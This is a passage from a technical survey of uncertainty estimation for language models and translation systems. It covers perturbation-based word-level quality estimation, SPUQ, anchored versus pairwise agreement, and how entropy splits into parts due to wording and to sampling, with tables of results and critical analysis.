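| Log probability | 0.241 | 0.149 | 0.112 | 0.257 |
| Supervised baseline | 0.370 | 0.247 | 0.131 | 0.273 |
| Perturbation | 0.287 | 0.180 | 0.218 | 0.270 |
| Perturbation, settings swapped | 0.274 | 0.167 | 0.206 | 0.284 |

Perturbation beats log probability in all four languages, but the lead is substantial only in Japanese. In Czech it is 0.013, which hardly justifies so much extra translation unless the user cannot see the model's probabilities.

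The supervised baseline is clearly better than perturbation for German and Chinese, where it had labels to learn from. Without labels, it ties with perturbation for Czech and does much worse for Japanese, perhaps because Japanese has little in common with the languages it trained on. None of the scores is high, and even the supervised baseline's 0.370 means that many good words are flagged or bad words missed.

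The last row shows the scores after the researchers swapped the two groups of settings, so that German and Czech used the Chinese ones, and Chinese and Japanese used the German ones. The Czech score rose by 0.014 and the other three fell by about 0.013. The method still beat log probability in all four cases, which is reassuring for someone who has no labels for tuning. But the swap moved the Czech score by as much as the method's entire lead over log probability in Czech, so that lead is weak evidence that the method is better there.

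Individual settings also had little effect on the score. Averaged over the other settings, the German score was 0.275 with Levenshtein alignment and 0.280 with Tercom. It ranged from 0.272 to 0.279 across four masked language models, and DistilBERT, a compact model, was only slightly behind the others. Which words were replaced had the largest effect, with German scores of 0.287 for content words and 0.269 for all tokens. For Chinese, replacing all tokens scored higher, at 0.177 compared with 0.169 for content words. Dinh and Niehues do not report how the score changes with fewer than 30 replacements, which would show whether the method works with much less computation.

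### Gender and word-sense errors

Dinh and Niehues object that supervised estimators miss unfamiliar kinds of error. They tested this with two sets of English sentences for translation into German. In WinoMT, a pronoun shows the gender of a person referred to by their job, as in "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation". In MuCoW, each sentence contains an ambiguous word. Both sets come with a program that identifies translations with the wrong gender or the wrong sense.

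The two systems tested were the translation model behind the WMT21 data, which was part of the supervised baseline's training, and Flan-UL2, a language model prompted to translate. Flan-UL2 was much worse. It chose the right gender 47.5% of the time, compared with 69.4% for the translation model, and the right sense 23% of the time, compared with 47.6%.

In the table, recall is the share of wrong-gender or wrong-sense words that a method flags as bad. Precision is the share of flagged words that have that particular error. The last column is recall divided by precision. If a method makes $H$ correct detections among $F$ flagged words, and the test set contains $E$ errors, then

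$$\frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}=\frac{H/E}{H/F}=\frac{F}{E},$$

which is the number of words the method flags for each error in the test set.

| Error and system | Method | Recall | Precision | Words flagged per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, translation model | Log probability | 0.175 | 0.036 | 4.9 |
| | Supervised baseline | 0.021 | 0.031 | 0.7 |
| | Perturbation | 0.391 | 0.045 | 8.7 |
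| Gender, Flan-UL2 | Log probability | 0.429 | 0.047 | 9.1 |
| | Supervised baseline | 0.065 | 0.036 | 1.8 |
| | Perturbation | 0.658 | 0.042 | 15.7 |
| Sense, translation model | Log probability | 0.137 | 0.007 | 20 |
| | Supervised baseline | 0.290 | 0.028 | 10 |
| | Perturbation | 0.339 | 0.009 | 38 |
| Sense, Flan-UL2 | Log probability | 0.347 | 0.005 | 69 |
| | Supervised baseline | 0.177 | 0.004 | 44 |
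| | Perturbation | 0.709 | 0.005 | 142 |

Perturbation has the highest recall in all four tests, and Dinh and Niehues conclude that it works better than a supervised estimator on unfamiliar errors and unfamiliar systems. They also report precision, because a method could get perfect recall by flagging every word. They argue that the method is not flagging words too freely, since the precision scores look similar.

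The last column shows that, on gender errors from the translation model, perturbation flags about 1.8 times as many words as log probability and about 13 times as many as the supervised baseline. Some of its extra recall must come from flagging more words.

If log probability used a looser threshold and flagged 8.7 words per error, as perturbation does, and its precision stayed at 0.036, its recall would rise from 0.175 to about 0.31, closing nearly two-thirds of the gap to perturbation's 0.391. This estimate is probably too high, since the extra words would be ones the system was more sure of. Perturbation therefore keeps its lead here, with both higher recall and higher precision. On gender errors from Flan-UL2, the same calculation gives log probability a recall of 0.74, compared with perturbation's 0.658, so neither method is clearly better on that test.

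The word-sense results are weaker still. For the translation model, perturbation finds 34% of the errors and the supervised baseline finds 29%, but the baseline flags only about a quarter as many words and is three times as precise. Most people checking translations would prefer the baseline. For Flan-UL2, perturbation flags twice as many words as log probability with the same precision, so it finds twice as many errors. This could be a good result, because precision normally falls as a method flags more words. But both methods could also be doing little better than chance, because flagging more words at random doesn't lower precision either. The paper does not report the share of all translated words that have the wrong sense, which would show which explanation is right.

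The low precision figures look worse than they are, partly because a flagged word that is wrong in some other way, such as tense, still counts against the method here. The word-sense figures also have only one significant digit, so the ratios calculated from them are approximate. A fairer test would set the thresholds so that every method flags the same number of words. The WMT21 scores are less open to this objection, because MCC also penalises a method for flagging good words.

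### What the list of influences explains

Perturbation produces a list of the source words whose replacement changed a translated word, and this list can show what the system relied on. Probabilities and trained estimators' scores don't show why a word should be distrusted.

WinoMT includes the sentence "The chief gave the housekeeper a tip because he was helpful." The translation model wrote *Haushälterin*, a female housekeeper, although "he" shows that the housekeeper is a man. Dinh and Niehues found that replacing "he" never changed *Haushälterin*, but replacing any of five other words ("chief", "gave", "tip", "was" or "helpful") made the output vary between the feminine and masculine forms. With a limit of two source words that can affect the translation in this way, the method flags *Haushälterin* as bad.

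The second example begins "If you're going toward the inn" and continues "may I offer you a place in my coach?" The system translated "coach" as *Trainer*, a sports coach. Replacing "'re", "going", "offer", "place" or "my" could change this translation, while replacing "you", "inn" or "I" made no difference. When "rent" or "reserve" replaced "offer", the system switched to *Bus*, which the researchers count as correct. Among the words for movement that replaced "going", only "traveling" and "wandering" had this effect. The system seems to connect the vehicle with a few words and to default to the sports coach when none of them is present.

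Influences like these are sometimes reasonable. An offer to *rent* someone a place in a coach is better evidence that *coach* means a vehicle, and a careful human translator would use it. The more ambiguous a word is, the more its correct translation should depend on the rest of the sentence. Step 5 counts all influences, reasonable or not, so it can penalise a system for using the context properly. A person who reads the list can tell which influences are reasonable, at least in a language pair they know.

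The count also leaves out the most telling fact about *Haushälterin*, that "he" had no influence on it. If the system had a stronger bias and wrote the feminine form regardless of the rest of the sentence, the word would have no influences, and the method would label this consistent error good even though the system was worse.

### Errors outside the method's reach

The method labels only words that appear in the translation. Dinh and Niehues say it is unsuitable for detecting untranslated parts of the source or judging the gaps between translated words. If a system left out "hot" and wrote that John met his wife in the spring of 1988, every translated word could be stable and get a good label. The same could happen if it dropped "not" from a medical instruction.

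Perturbation could in principle reveal some omissions. If a word is missing from the original translation but appears after most edits to the source, there is good reason to suspect the original translation. The alignment step loses this evidence because it discards any word in a new translation that has no counterpart in the original one. A natural extension of the method would be to keep those words.

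Correct alternative translations cause the opposite problem, false alarms. "I will begin" and "I will start" are both good translations of *Ich werde anfangen*, and in a longer sentence, replacing an unrelated word may switch the system from one to the other. The aligner compares spellings, so it treats this harmless switch like the switch from *Quelle* to *Frühjahr*. Words with several good translations will therefore tend to have more influences. Comparing meanings, as semantic entropy does for whole answers, would reduce the problem but would need another model.

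### Later work

One extension applies the idea to speech translation by altering the recording, but no published work appears to replicate these results or test the same procedure on the translation systems of 2025 and 2026. The figures above therefore describe an older generation of systems. Stronger systems may react less to a replaced word, as the near absence of collapses in well-resourced languages suggests. That would reduce false alarms, but the remaining errors might be the stable ones that the method cannot detect.

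The closest recent comparison, *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), tested ten ways of finding wrong words without training on labels, using three models and 12 translation directions. All ten rely on a model's probabilities or other internal values, and none edits the source.

One of the strongest methods nevertheless resembles perturbation. It switches off random parts of the translation model in ten separate runs and measures how much the probability of each word varies. On one of the three datasets, Wikipedia text in six target languages, its average precision over all thresholds was 0.47. Random scores would get 0.34, and a leading supervised estimator got 0.43 with its standard labels and 0.56 with its probabilities. Perturbation in this broader sense therefore still has merit for translation, though disturbing the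 model instead of the input requires access to the model's internals.

Sarti and colleagues also give a reason to distrust small leads. In one dataset, six professional editors had each corrected the same translations. When the researchers used only one editor's corrections as labels, the uncertainty ranges of the best methods largely overlapped, and the ranking could change depending on the editor. A lead of 0.013 or even 0.046 in the WMT21 table might therefore disappear with a different annotator.

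Dinh and Niehues, who invented the method, have since turned to probabilities. *Sigmoid Head for Quality Estimation under Language Ambiguity* (2026) addresses the problem that equally good wordings, such as "begin" and "start", compete for the same probability. It adds a second output layer that scores each candidate word separately, so both can score highly. The layer trains on ordinary translation data and needs no quality labels. For English-to-German translations by a small model, its scores had a correlation of 0.586 with a reference-based quality score, compared with 0.199 for standard probabilities and 0.722 for a supervised estimator. The new layer adds little computation to the original translation, whereas the 2023 method might need 180 more translations, but using it requires the ability to train and run an extra layer on the model. The main comparisons do not include the 2023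 method, so they do not show which of the two is more accurate.

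## Rewording a prompt and scoring agreement between the answers

Answers to a reworded question are harder to align word by word than translations of nearly identical sentences, so most methods compare whole answers and count how many agree. The main choice is which answers to compare.

### How SPUQ works

Sampling with Perturbation for Uncertainty Quantification (SPUQ), a method by Gao and colleagues, can change both the wording of a prompt and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the decoding is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token, and higher values give less probable tokens a better chance.

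1. Send the original prompt $x_0$ at the original temperature $T_0$ and keep the answer $y_0$.
2. Make $k$ changed versions $(x_i, T_i)$ by paraphrasing, adding filler characters or changing the system message.
3. Run the model once on each version to get the answers $y_1,\dots,y_k$.
4. Combine the answers into a confidence score between 0 and 1.

There are two ways to do step 4. The inter-sample score compares each new answer with the original one:

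$$c_{\text{inter}}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, s(y_0,y_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i},\qquad w_i=s(x_0,x_i).$$

Here $s$ is the similarity of two texts, from 0 to 1. The formula uses it both to compare answers and to give less weight to prompts that are less similar to the original prompt. Suppose three rewordings have weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. If the first two answers match the original answer exactly and the third has a similarity of 0 to it, the score is 1.7/2.2, or 0.77. Without weights it would be 0.67.

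For yes or no answers, $s(y_0,y_i)$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For longer answers, Gao and colleagues tried three measures and got the best results from RougeL, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. RougeL captures meaning only crudely. The conflicting answers "He was born in Paris" and "He was born in Lyon" have a similarity of 0.80, while "He was born in Paris" and "Paris", which agree, have a similarity of 0.33. RougeL may also have had an advantage in these tests, because Gao and colleagues used word overlap with a reference answer to decide how correct the longer answers were.

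The intra-sample score is an average of separate confidence scores, one for each answer:

$$c_{\text{intra}}=\frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{i=0}^{k} c(x_i,y_i).$$

Each $c(x_i,y_i)$ comes from token probabilities or from stated confidence, with "low", "medium" and "high" counting as 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Averaging should reduce the effect of arbitrary wording choices. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) used equivalent prompts to ask models for their confidence in the same fixed answers, and changing the prompt alone moved between 4.0% and 9.1% of the answers across a confidence threshold of 0.8.

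This average can combine confidence in answers that contradict each other. In the Jay-Z example, the five token probabilities average 92%, even though two of the four new answers contradict the original. Gao and colleagues nevertheless found the intra-sample score competitive, and neither way of combining the answers did best on every test.

### The results and the effect of temperature

Gao and colleagues tested SPUQ on five models from 2022 and 2023: GPT-3, ChatGPT, GPT-4, PaLM2 and PaLM2-Chat. They used two question sets with yes-or-no answers and two with free-form answers. For each combination of model and question set, they chose the kind of edit, the temperature and the scoring rule on a development set of 30 examples with known answers. They repeated this with five different development sets and averaged the results.

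SPUQ's ECE was about 50% lower on average than the other methods', with reductions of 30% to 70% depending on the model and the questions. On XSUM, a set of news articles to summarise, GPT-3 had an ECE of 0.386 with token probabilities, 0.393 with repeated sampling and 0.214 with SPUQ. ChatGPT's was 0.406 with repeated sampling and 0.209 with SPUQ. Even with SPUQ, the scores were off by about 21 points on average, so they are still a poor guide to the actual quality of a summary.

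The correlation between confidence and accuracy rose with the number of rewordings, $k$, and levelled off at about $k=5$. Paraphrasing gave a lower ECE than filler characters or new system messages in more than half of the tests.

As tested, SPUQ needs some labels for its development set. Thirty examples are very few for estimating ECE, and the chosen settings varied between development sets. For GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, three of the five sets led to paraphrasing with the temperature raised by 0.3, which gave a test ECE of 0.082. Another led to paraphrasing with the temperature raised by 1.3 (ECE 0.102), and the last led to adding filler characters with the temperature also raised by 1.3 (ECE 0.103).

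The main result is hard to interpret because all five settings raise the temperature. The repeated-sampling baseline used the original settings, so SPUQ differed from it in both wording and temperature. In Gao and colleagues' own tests, raising the temperature tended to lower ECE, although varying it at random did not help.

When a model chooses between two one-token answers, the logarithm of the odds is inversely proportional to the temperature. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 2.0 lowers a probability of 95% to 74%, and one of 80% to 62%. The average over two such questions falls from 88% to 68%. If the model is right on 70% of such questions, it is now much better calibrated. But the two questions are still in the same order, so the new probabilities are no better at showing which answer is wrong. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via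 Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports a similar effect without rewording. Adjusting the temperature improved the uncertainty scores, mainly through better calibration.

*Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of rewording while keeping the temperature and the number of answers fixed. GPT-3.5 answered 1,000 TriviaQA questions six times each at a temperature of 1, and the score was the spread of the answers' embeddings. Its AUROC was 79.0% when all six answers came from one wording and 84.9% when each came from a different paraphrase. On Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries, the AUROC rose from 66.8% to 69.6%. Twelve answers to a single wording of the TriviaQA questions reached 83.5%, still below the result for six paraphrases, though this comparison doesn't count the extra work of writing the paraphrases.

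Raising the temperature also increased AUROC in these experiments, but unlike paraphrasing, it made the answers less accurate. A plausible reason temperature can help with ranking, despite the arithmetic above, is that six samples are usually too few to distinguish an answer the model gives 99% of the time from one it gives 95% of the time. A higher temperature makes the difference easier to detect.

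Rewording therefore has an effect of its own, at least for GPT-3.5, but the size of the effect depends on the model. Spreading the twelve answers to each TriviaQA question over six paraphrases raised the AUROC of Llama 2's chat version from 79.2% to 83.6%. The base version, which lacks the extra training that makes a model a chatbot, gained almost nothing (87.5% to 88.1%). It is still unclear how much of SPUQ's 50% reduction in ECE came from rewording, because Cox and colleagues measured AUROC and not ECE.

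### Anchored and pairwise agreement

SPUQ's inter-sample score is a weighted form of anchored agreement, the share of new answers that match the original. Bao and colleagues use pairwise agreement, the share of pairs of new answers that agree. For $K$ edited prompts, the two scores are

$$A=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\{y_i=y_0\},\qquad P=\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\mathbf{1}\{y_i=y_j\neq\varnothing\},$$

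where $\varnothing$ stands for a response in which the program could find no answer.

Wang and Zhang distinguish confidence in a particular answer from uncertainty about an input. Anchored agreement measures confidence in the answer. Pairwise agreement, like semantic entropy, measures uncertainty about the input, so its value is the same whichever answer the user received.

Three multiple-choice maths problems that Bao and colleagues gave to Qwen3-8B show how far apart the scores can be. The first, harp_3818, is the problem scored both ways in the opening section.

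| Problem | Correct answer | Original answer | Answers to the seven edited versions | Anchored | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| harp_3818 | E | E | E, A, E, A, none, A, none | 2/7 = 0.29 | 4/21 = 0.19 |
| harp_1008 | B | D | B, B, B, B, B, B, B | 0/7 = 0 | 21/21 = 1 |
| harp_1513 | B | A | B, B, A, C, A, D, D | 2/7 = 0.29 | 3/21 = 0.14 |

Problem harp_1008 gives $\sqrt{x+2}=2$ and asks for $(x+2)^2$, which is 16. The model chose the wrong option for the original wording and the right one for all seven edited versions. Anchored agreement is zero, so a program using it would reject the wrong answer. Pairwise agreement among the edited versions is perfect, and a program that trusted the original answer for that reason would accept the wrong answer.

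Pairwise agreement still helps predict how hard a problem is for models in general, which was Bao and colleagues' aim. Of the eight models in the study's reference group, only one missed harp_1008, six missed harp_3818, and all eight missed harp_1513. But pairwise agreement is the wrong choice for deciding whether to use an answer that the model has already given.

Replacing the original answer with the most common new one corrects harp_1008 but makes harp_3818 wrong, because A gets three votes there and the correct answer, E, gets two. Including the original answer in the vote ties A and E at three each.

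Anchored agreement can also fail to separate a right answer from a wrong one. It is 0.29 for both harp_3818 and harp_1513, though only one of the original answers is right, so any threshold would accept both or reject both.

The scores also need different thresholds. If six of seven new answers agree, pairwise agreement is 15/21, or 0.71. Anchored agreement is 0.86 if the original answer matches those six, and 0.14 if it matches the seventh.

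Missing answers lower both scores. For harp_3818, the program found no answer in the responses to the dialogue and Chinese versions. Excluding those two would make the anchored score 2/5 and the pairwise score 4/10, both 0.40. Bao and colleagues never count a missing answer as a match, even with another missing answer, and they always divide by 21. Otherwise, a model that answered none of the versions would look perfectly consistent. The drawback is that a formatting failure looks the same as a changed answer.

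Missing answers lower pairwise agreement more than anchored agreement because, with seven answers, each missing one prevents a match in six pairs. If five answers agree and match the original while two are missing, anchored agreement is 0.71 and pairwise agreement is 0.48. It makes sense to report missing answers separately or to ask again. Discarding them without saying so could lose information, since a model may run out of space because a problem is hard.

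### Rewording as a way to recover hidden probabilities

In *Just rephrase it!*, Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024) wanted a method that people could use by hand with a closed model. The user asks the question in several ways and counts how often each answer appears. They tested four kinds of rewording: "reword" replaces words with synonyms, "rephrase" also changes the sentence structure, "paraphrase" rebuilds the question, and "expansion" adds detail. The model under test wrote the rewordings without seeing the answer options.

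They took the most common answer to ten rewordings as the model's answer and its share of the ten answers as the confidence score. This is anchored agreement with a different anchor. The method would have answered harp_1008 correctly with 100% confidence.

Their argument for the method begins with a model that always gives its most probable answer. Suppose only two answers, A and B, are possible. Let $m$ be the margin in favour of A in the model's final layer, averaged over the rewordings. The hidden probability of A is $1/(1+e^{-m})$. The model answers A whenever $m$ is positive, so a user sees the same answer whether that probability is 51% or 99%.

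Each rewording shifts the margin by some amount $\delta$, and the answer remains A as long as $m+\delta>0$. Suppose the shifts follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve much like the normal one, with its centre at zero and a scale of $s$. The share of rewordings that produce A is then

$$P(\delta>-m)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m/s}}.$$

If $s=1$, this is exactly the probability that the provider does not show, so counting answers would recover it. For example, a margin of 1.39 corresponds to a probability of 80%, and 80% of rewordings would produce A.

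The argument depends heavily on the size of the shifts. With the same margin, mild rewordings with $s=0.5$ would give a share of 94%, and strong ones with $s=2$ would give 67%. Yang and colleagues checked the distribution for Mistral-7B with expanded questions and found it roughly logistic, but someone using a closed model cannot check this. The order of the scores would stay the same if $s$ were the same for every question, so the method is better justified for ranking answers than for recovering probabilities.

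The shifts must also centre on zero, so rewordings must not favour one answer. One of the expanded questions probably breaks this condition. The original asks which part of the digestive system first changes food chemically, and the correct option is saliva. The expanded version adds "through enzyme secretion", and two of the wrong options mention enzymes while the correct one does not.

The method is meant for closed models, but the experiments used three open ones, which allowed the scores to be compared with the real probabilities. The table shows the results for ARC-Challenge. For each model, the rewording row uses whichever of the four kinds of rewording had the lowest Brier score. The Brier score here sums the squared errors over all answer options, so it runs from 0 to 2.

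| Model | Source of the score | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Probabilities | 74.2% | 74.1% | 0.252 | 0.503 |
| | Rewording | 60.2% | 84.7% | 0.133 | 0.509 |
| Llama-2-7B | Probabilities | 48.3% | 62.1% | 0.362 | 0.853 |
| | Rewording | 37.3% | 68.7% | 0.112 | 0.778 |
| Llama-2-13B | Probabilities | 50.8% | 66.9% | 0.132 | 0.704 |
| | Rewording | 44.5% | 72.1% | 0.084 | 0.714 |

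Yang and colleagues conclude that rewording works about as well as access to the model's probabilities. Rewording had a higher AUROC in all nine combinations of model and question set, but the two methods were scoring different answers. Mistral-7B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell by 14 points with rewording, and some of the extra errors probably came from rewordings that garbled the question. Such errors tend to come with scattered answers, which makes them easy to detect and raises AUROC. The Brier score accounts for the lost accuracy, and on that measure the probabilities did better in seven of the nine combinations, usually by a small amount.

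A user could probably avoid the accuracy loss by keeping the original answer and using the rewordings only to score it, as SPUQ does, but Yang and colleagues did not test this. They found that the Brier score was best with about five rewordings, close to the number at which SPUQ's results levelled off. With more rewordings, AUROC and ECE continued to improve but accuracy declined.

The ECE figures also suggest that rewording does more than recover the hidden probabilities. If it only reproduced them, it would be just as overconfident as they are, but its ECE was lower in eight of the nine combinations. The rewordings were probably strong enough to lower the scores, much as a higher temperature does. Yang and colleagues make a similar point about random decoding, where they combine the two sources of variation as $s=\sqrt{s_{\text{decoding}}^2+s_{\text{rewording}}^2}$.

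With random decoding, the benefit of rewording varied widely between models. On ARC-Challenge, repeated sampling of the unchanged question gave Mistral-7B an AUROC of 60%, and adding rewordings raised it to between 82% and 86%. For Llama-2-13B, repeated sampling alone had a higher AUROC than any of the four kinds of rewording on all three question sets, and it was also more accurate. Rewording may add little when a model's answers already vary from sample to sample.

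### A predictor trained on responses to edits

The methods so far give every kind of edit the same role in the score. Pedapati and colleagues instead collect responses to several kinds of edit and train a small model to work out how much each should count. They use six strategies:

- repeat the unchanged prompt with different decoding methods
- back-translate the text
- reorder sentences that contain names
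- repeat a sentence that contains a name
- remove common words such as "the" and "are", but keep negations
- split the response in two and check whether the parts contradict each other.

The edits apply to the accompanying passage if there is one, and otherwise to the question. Each of the first five strategies produces five answers and two features: the number of groups of answers that mean the same, and the average word overlap between answers. The last strategy adds one feature and needs no further answers. Logistic regression then turns the features $f_j$ into a probability that the original answer is correct:

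$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\sum_j \beta_j f_j)}}.$$

The weights $\beta_j$ come from 1,000 questions with known answers. Pedapati and colleagues count an answer as correct if its word-overlap score against the reference is above 0.3.

They compared this predictor with seven scores that need no training, including semantic entropy and average stated confidence. The table shows AUROC on four question sets, with the best of the seven before the arrow and the trained predictor after it.

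| Questions | Llama-2-13B | Flan-UL2 | Mistral-7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 79% → 88% | 87% → 95% | 76% → 81% | 94% → 96% |
| SQuAD | 74% → 83% | 70% → 80% | 70% → 84% | 86% → 91% |
| CoQA | 78% → 92% | 79% → 87% | 79% → 81% | 91% → 95% |
| Natural Questions | 75% → 85% | 86% → 93% | 78% → 83% | 90% → 93% |

The predictor scored best in every cell, and its ECE of 0.01 to 0.06 was also the lowest each time. It did less well on summaries. For the summarisation model BART, its AUROC was 57% on both sets of articles, slightly below that of plain word overlap between repeated summaries.

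The other methods' scores hardly changed when Pedapati and colleagues gave them the same number of model calls, so having more answers per question does not explain the lead. Labels more likely explain part of it, especially the low ECE, because logistic regression fits its probabilities to known outcomes. With 250 labelled questions instead of 1,000, the predictor's AUROC for GPT-4 fell to 92% on TriviaQA and 90% on Natural Questions, which is no better than the best untrained score.

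It is also unclear how much the edits contribute. In 10 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, including all those with TriviaQA and CoQA, the feature with the largest weight came from repeating the unchanged prompt. The top feature came from reordering sentences for all four models on SQuAD, where each question comes with a passage, and from back-translation for three of the four on Natural Questions. These rankings are only a rough guide, since correlated features can share their weight arbitrarily. The paper does not include a second predictor trained only on answers to the unchanged prompt, which would show how much the edits add.

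A predictor trained on one model's answers can rank another model's answers well. In 45 of the 48 ways to train on one model and test on another across the four question sets, AUROC was no more than four points below that of a predictor trained on the target model. The worst case was on CoQA, where a predictor trained on Llama-2-13B scored 79% on Flan-UL2's answers, compared with 87% for one trained on Flan-UL2. That 79% equals the best untrained score. A team that trains a predictor on one model's labelled answers could therefore probably reuse it after switching to another model.

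The reused predictor's probabilities are less well supported than its ranking, because the transfer tests measure how well the scores order the answers but not ECE. A predictor trained on an accurate model may well give probabilities that are too high for a weaker one, even if it ranks the answers correctly. Pedapati and colleagues also expect transfer between question sets to be harder than transfer between models, partly because only some sets come with passages. Reordering sentences was the most useful edit for SQuAD, but it can barely change a one-line trivia question.

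## Separating sensitivity to wording from sampling noise

When a reworded question gets a different answer, the cause may be random decoding rather than the rewording, since the original question might also have produced a different answer if asked again. SPUQ asks each rewording once, so its score mixes the two effects. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026), which uses the same setup for programming tasks, notes that its own scores mix them too. Separating the effects requires either the model's probabilities or several answers to each wording.

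### Splitting the entropy

Suppose a question has $K$ wordings, and $p(y\mid x_i)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to wording $x_i$. Averaging over the wordings gives $\bar p(y)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_i p(y\mid x_i)$, the distribution of answers for someone who picks a wording at random. Its entropy splits exactly into two parts:

$$H(\bar p)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}H\big(p(\cdot\mid x_i)\big)+I(Y;X).$$

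The first part is the average entropy per wording, which is the uncertainty that remains once the wording is fixed. The second, $I(Y;X)$, is the mutual information between wording and answer, or how much knowing the wording helps to predict the answer. It is zero if every wording gives the same distribution of answers, and it can't be negative because the entropy of an average of distributions is at least the average of their entropies.

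For the Jay-Z question, Gao and colleagues list the probability of each answer. If every answer is either yes or no, a "yes" at 83% means a "no" at 17%. The entropies below are in bits, so an even split between yes and no has an entropy of 1.

| Wording | Answer | Probability of "no" | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | No | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| "Is it likely" | Yes | 0.17 | 0.66 |
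| "Hit" for "reach" | No | 0.97 | 0.19 |
| Kendrick Lamar first | Yes | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| "Is it possible" | No | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| Average | | 0.614 | 0.37 |

A 61.4% chance of "no" has an entropy of 0.96 bits, close to the maximum. The average entropy per wording is 0.37 bits, so the other 0.59 bits, or 61% of the total, come from differences in wording. Someone who sampled answers to only the original question would miss this, because those answers have an entropy of 0.40 bits. About nine in ten would be "no", which is wrong.

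The same split works for other measures of spread. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (Walha, Gruber and colleagues, 2025) proves this for any concave measure, meaning one where the spread of an averaged distribution is never less than the average spread of the distributions that went into it. Cox and colleagues use the variance of the answers' embeddings, because entropy requires sorting answers into groups and ignores partial similarity. The choice of measure affects how much of the spread is attributed to wording. If the Jay-Z answers are coded as 0 and 1, wording accounts for 71% of the variance, compared with 61% of the entropy.

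### Few answers exaggerate the effect of wording

A user who sees only text has to estimate these quantities from samples, and small samples bias the estimates. With one answer per wording, the entropy within each wording is always zero, so all the variation appears to come from the wording. The five Jay-Z answers, three "no" and two "yes", would give 0.97 bits of mutual information and no sampling noise. But a model insensitive to wording, with a 61.4% probability of answering "no" for every wording, would produce the same split about a third of the time.

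Sampling more answers per wording reduces the bias slowly. This insensitive model's true average entropy is 0.96 bits. Estimates would average 0.47 bits with two answers per wording and 0.79 bits with five. Most of the shortfall would look like sensitivity to wording.

Variance has the same problem in a simpler form. The average of $n$ random answers still has $1/n$ of the variance of a single answer. Cox and colleagues therefore expect wording to account for about $1/n$ of the total variance even in a model that ignores wording, and they treat only the excess as sensitivity. They compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on TriviaQA, using two wordings of each question and six answers to each wording. Wording accounted for 34% of the variance in the base version and 38% in the chat version, compared with the 17% expected if wording had no effect. They conclude that the training that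 turned Llama 2 into a chatbot made it more sensitive to wording.

That conclusion may depend heavily on a detail of the calculation. To avoid dividing by zero, the formula adds a tiny constant to the variance due to wording and twice that constant to the total. A question whose twelve answers all agree therefore gets a share of 50%, although it shows no sensitivity. If the published figures are averages over questions, as the definition suggests, a model whose answers did not depend on wording, and whose twelve answers agreed on half the questions, would score 33%. Chat models tend to give more uniform answers, which would raise their share further.

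The layout with six wordings and two answers to each avoids this problem, because the expected share is itself 50%. There the shares were 52.8% for the base version and 53.5% for the chat version. On Natural Questions they were 53.4% and 54.6%. These figures still suggest some sensitivity to wording, but much less, and the two versions differ by about one percentage point.

### Both parts help to predict errors

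Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, measured sensitivity to wording and sampling noise in separate runs. For wording, they gave the model five paraphrases of each question and used greedy decoding (temperature 0), which removes sampling noise. For sampling, they asked the original question five times. In each case, the score was the semantic entropy of the five answers.

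On TriviaQA, the wording score had an AUROC of 70.5% for Llama 3 8B and 76.1% for Gemma 3 27B, while the sampling score had 73.1% and 63.6%. The two scores also complemented each other. 17% of answers were wrong when both scores were low, compared with 83% when both were high. On maths problems, no score was much better than guessing, but Taparia and colleagues counted an answer as correct if enough of its words matched the reference. This is a poor test for maths because a single digit can make the answer wrong.

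Cox and colleagues' results suggest that separating the variance due to wording from the variance due to sampling matters little for ranking answers. When GPT-3.5 answered each TriviaQA question three times for each of four wordings, the AUROC was 87.4% for the total variance, 87.0% for the part due to wording and 86.9% for the part due to sampling. Using several wordings mattered more, since the AUROC with a single wording was 83.5%.

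Knowing the source of the uncertainty is more useful for deciding what to do about a doubtful answer. If the question is ambiguous, the system can ask the user what they meant. If the model doesn't know the answer, a search or a stronger model is more likely to help.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers have standard names for these two causes. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) defines aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible noise or ambiguity in the task, and epistemic uncertainty as the model's lack of knowledge, which more data or computation could in principle reduce. For example, everyone's uncertainty about a fair coin toss is aleatoric, while a person who has forgotten the capital of Mongolia has epistemic uncertainty about it.

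Before language models, researchers applied the entropy formula to ensembles of models trained on the same data. In that setting, $X$ is the choice of model instead of the choice of wording. If every model assigns a coin toss a 50% chance of heads, the average entropy is high and the mutual information is zero, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. If half the models put nearly all their probability on one answer and half put it on another, the training data was not enough to determine the answer, and the disagreement is epistemic.

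Gao and colleagues apply these labels to prompts, treating sensitivity to rewording as epistemic and variation between samples as aleatoric. Cox and colleagues and *Inv-Entropy* do the same. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, reverse the labels. In their method, a language model writes several clarifications of a question, each settling what the question leaves open. For "Who is the president of this country?", one clarification states that the country is the US, and others name other countries. The main model then answers each clarified question several times. They classify disagreement between the answers to different clarifications as aleatoric, because it comes from the ambiguity of the original question, and the uncertainty that remains after clarification as epistemic.

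| What varies | Mutual information | Average entropy or variance |
|---|---|---|
| The model, in an ensemble | epistemic | aleatoric |
| Paraphrases (Cox and colleagues) | epistemic | aleatoric |
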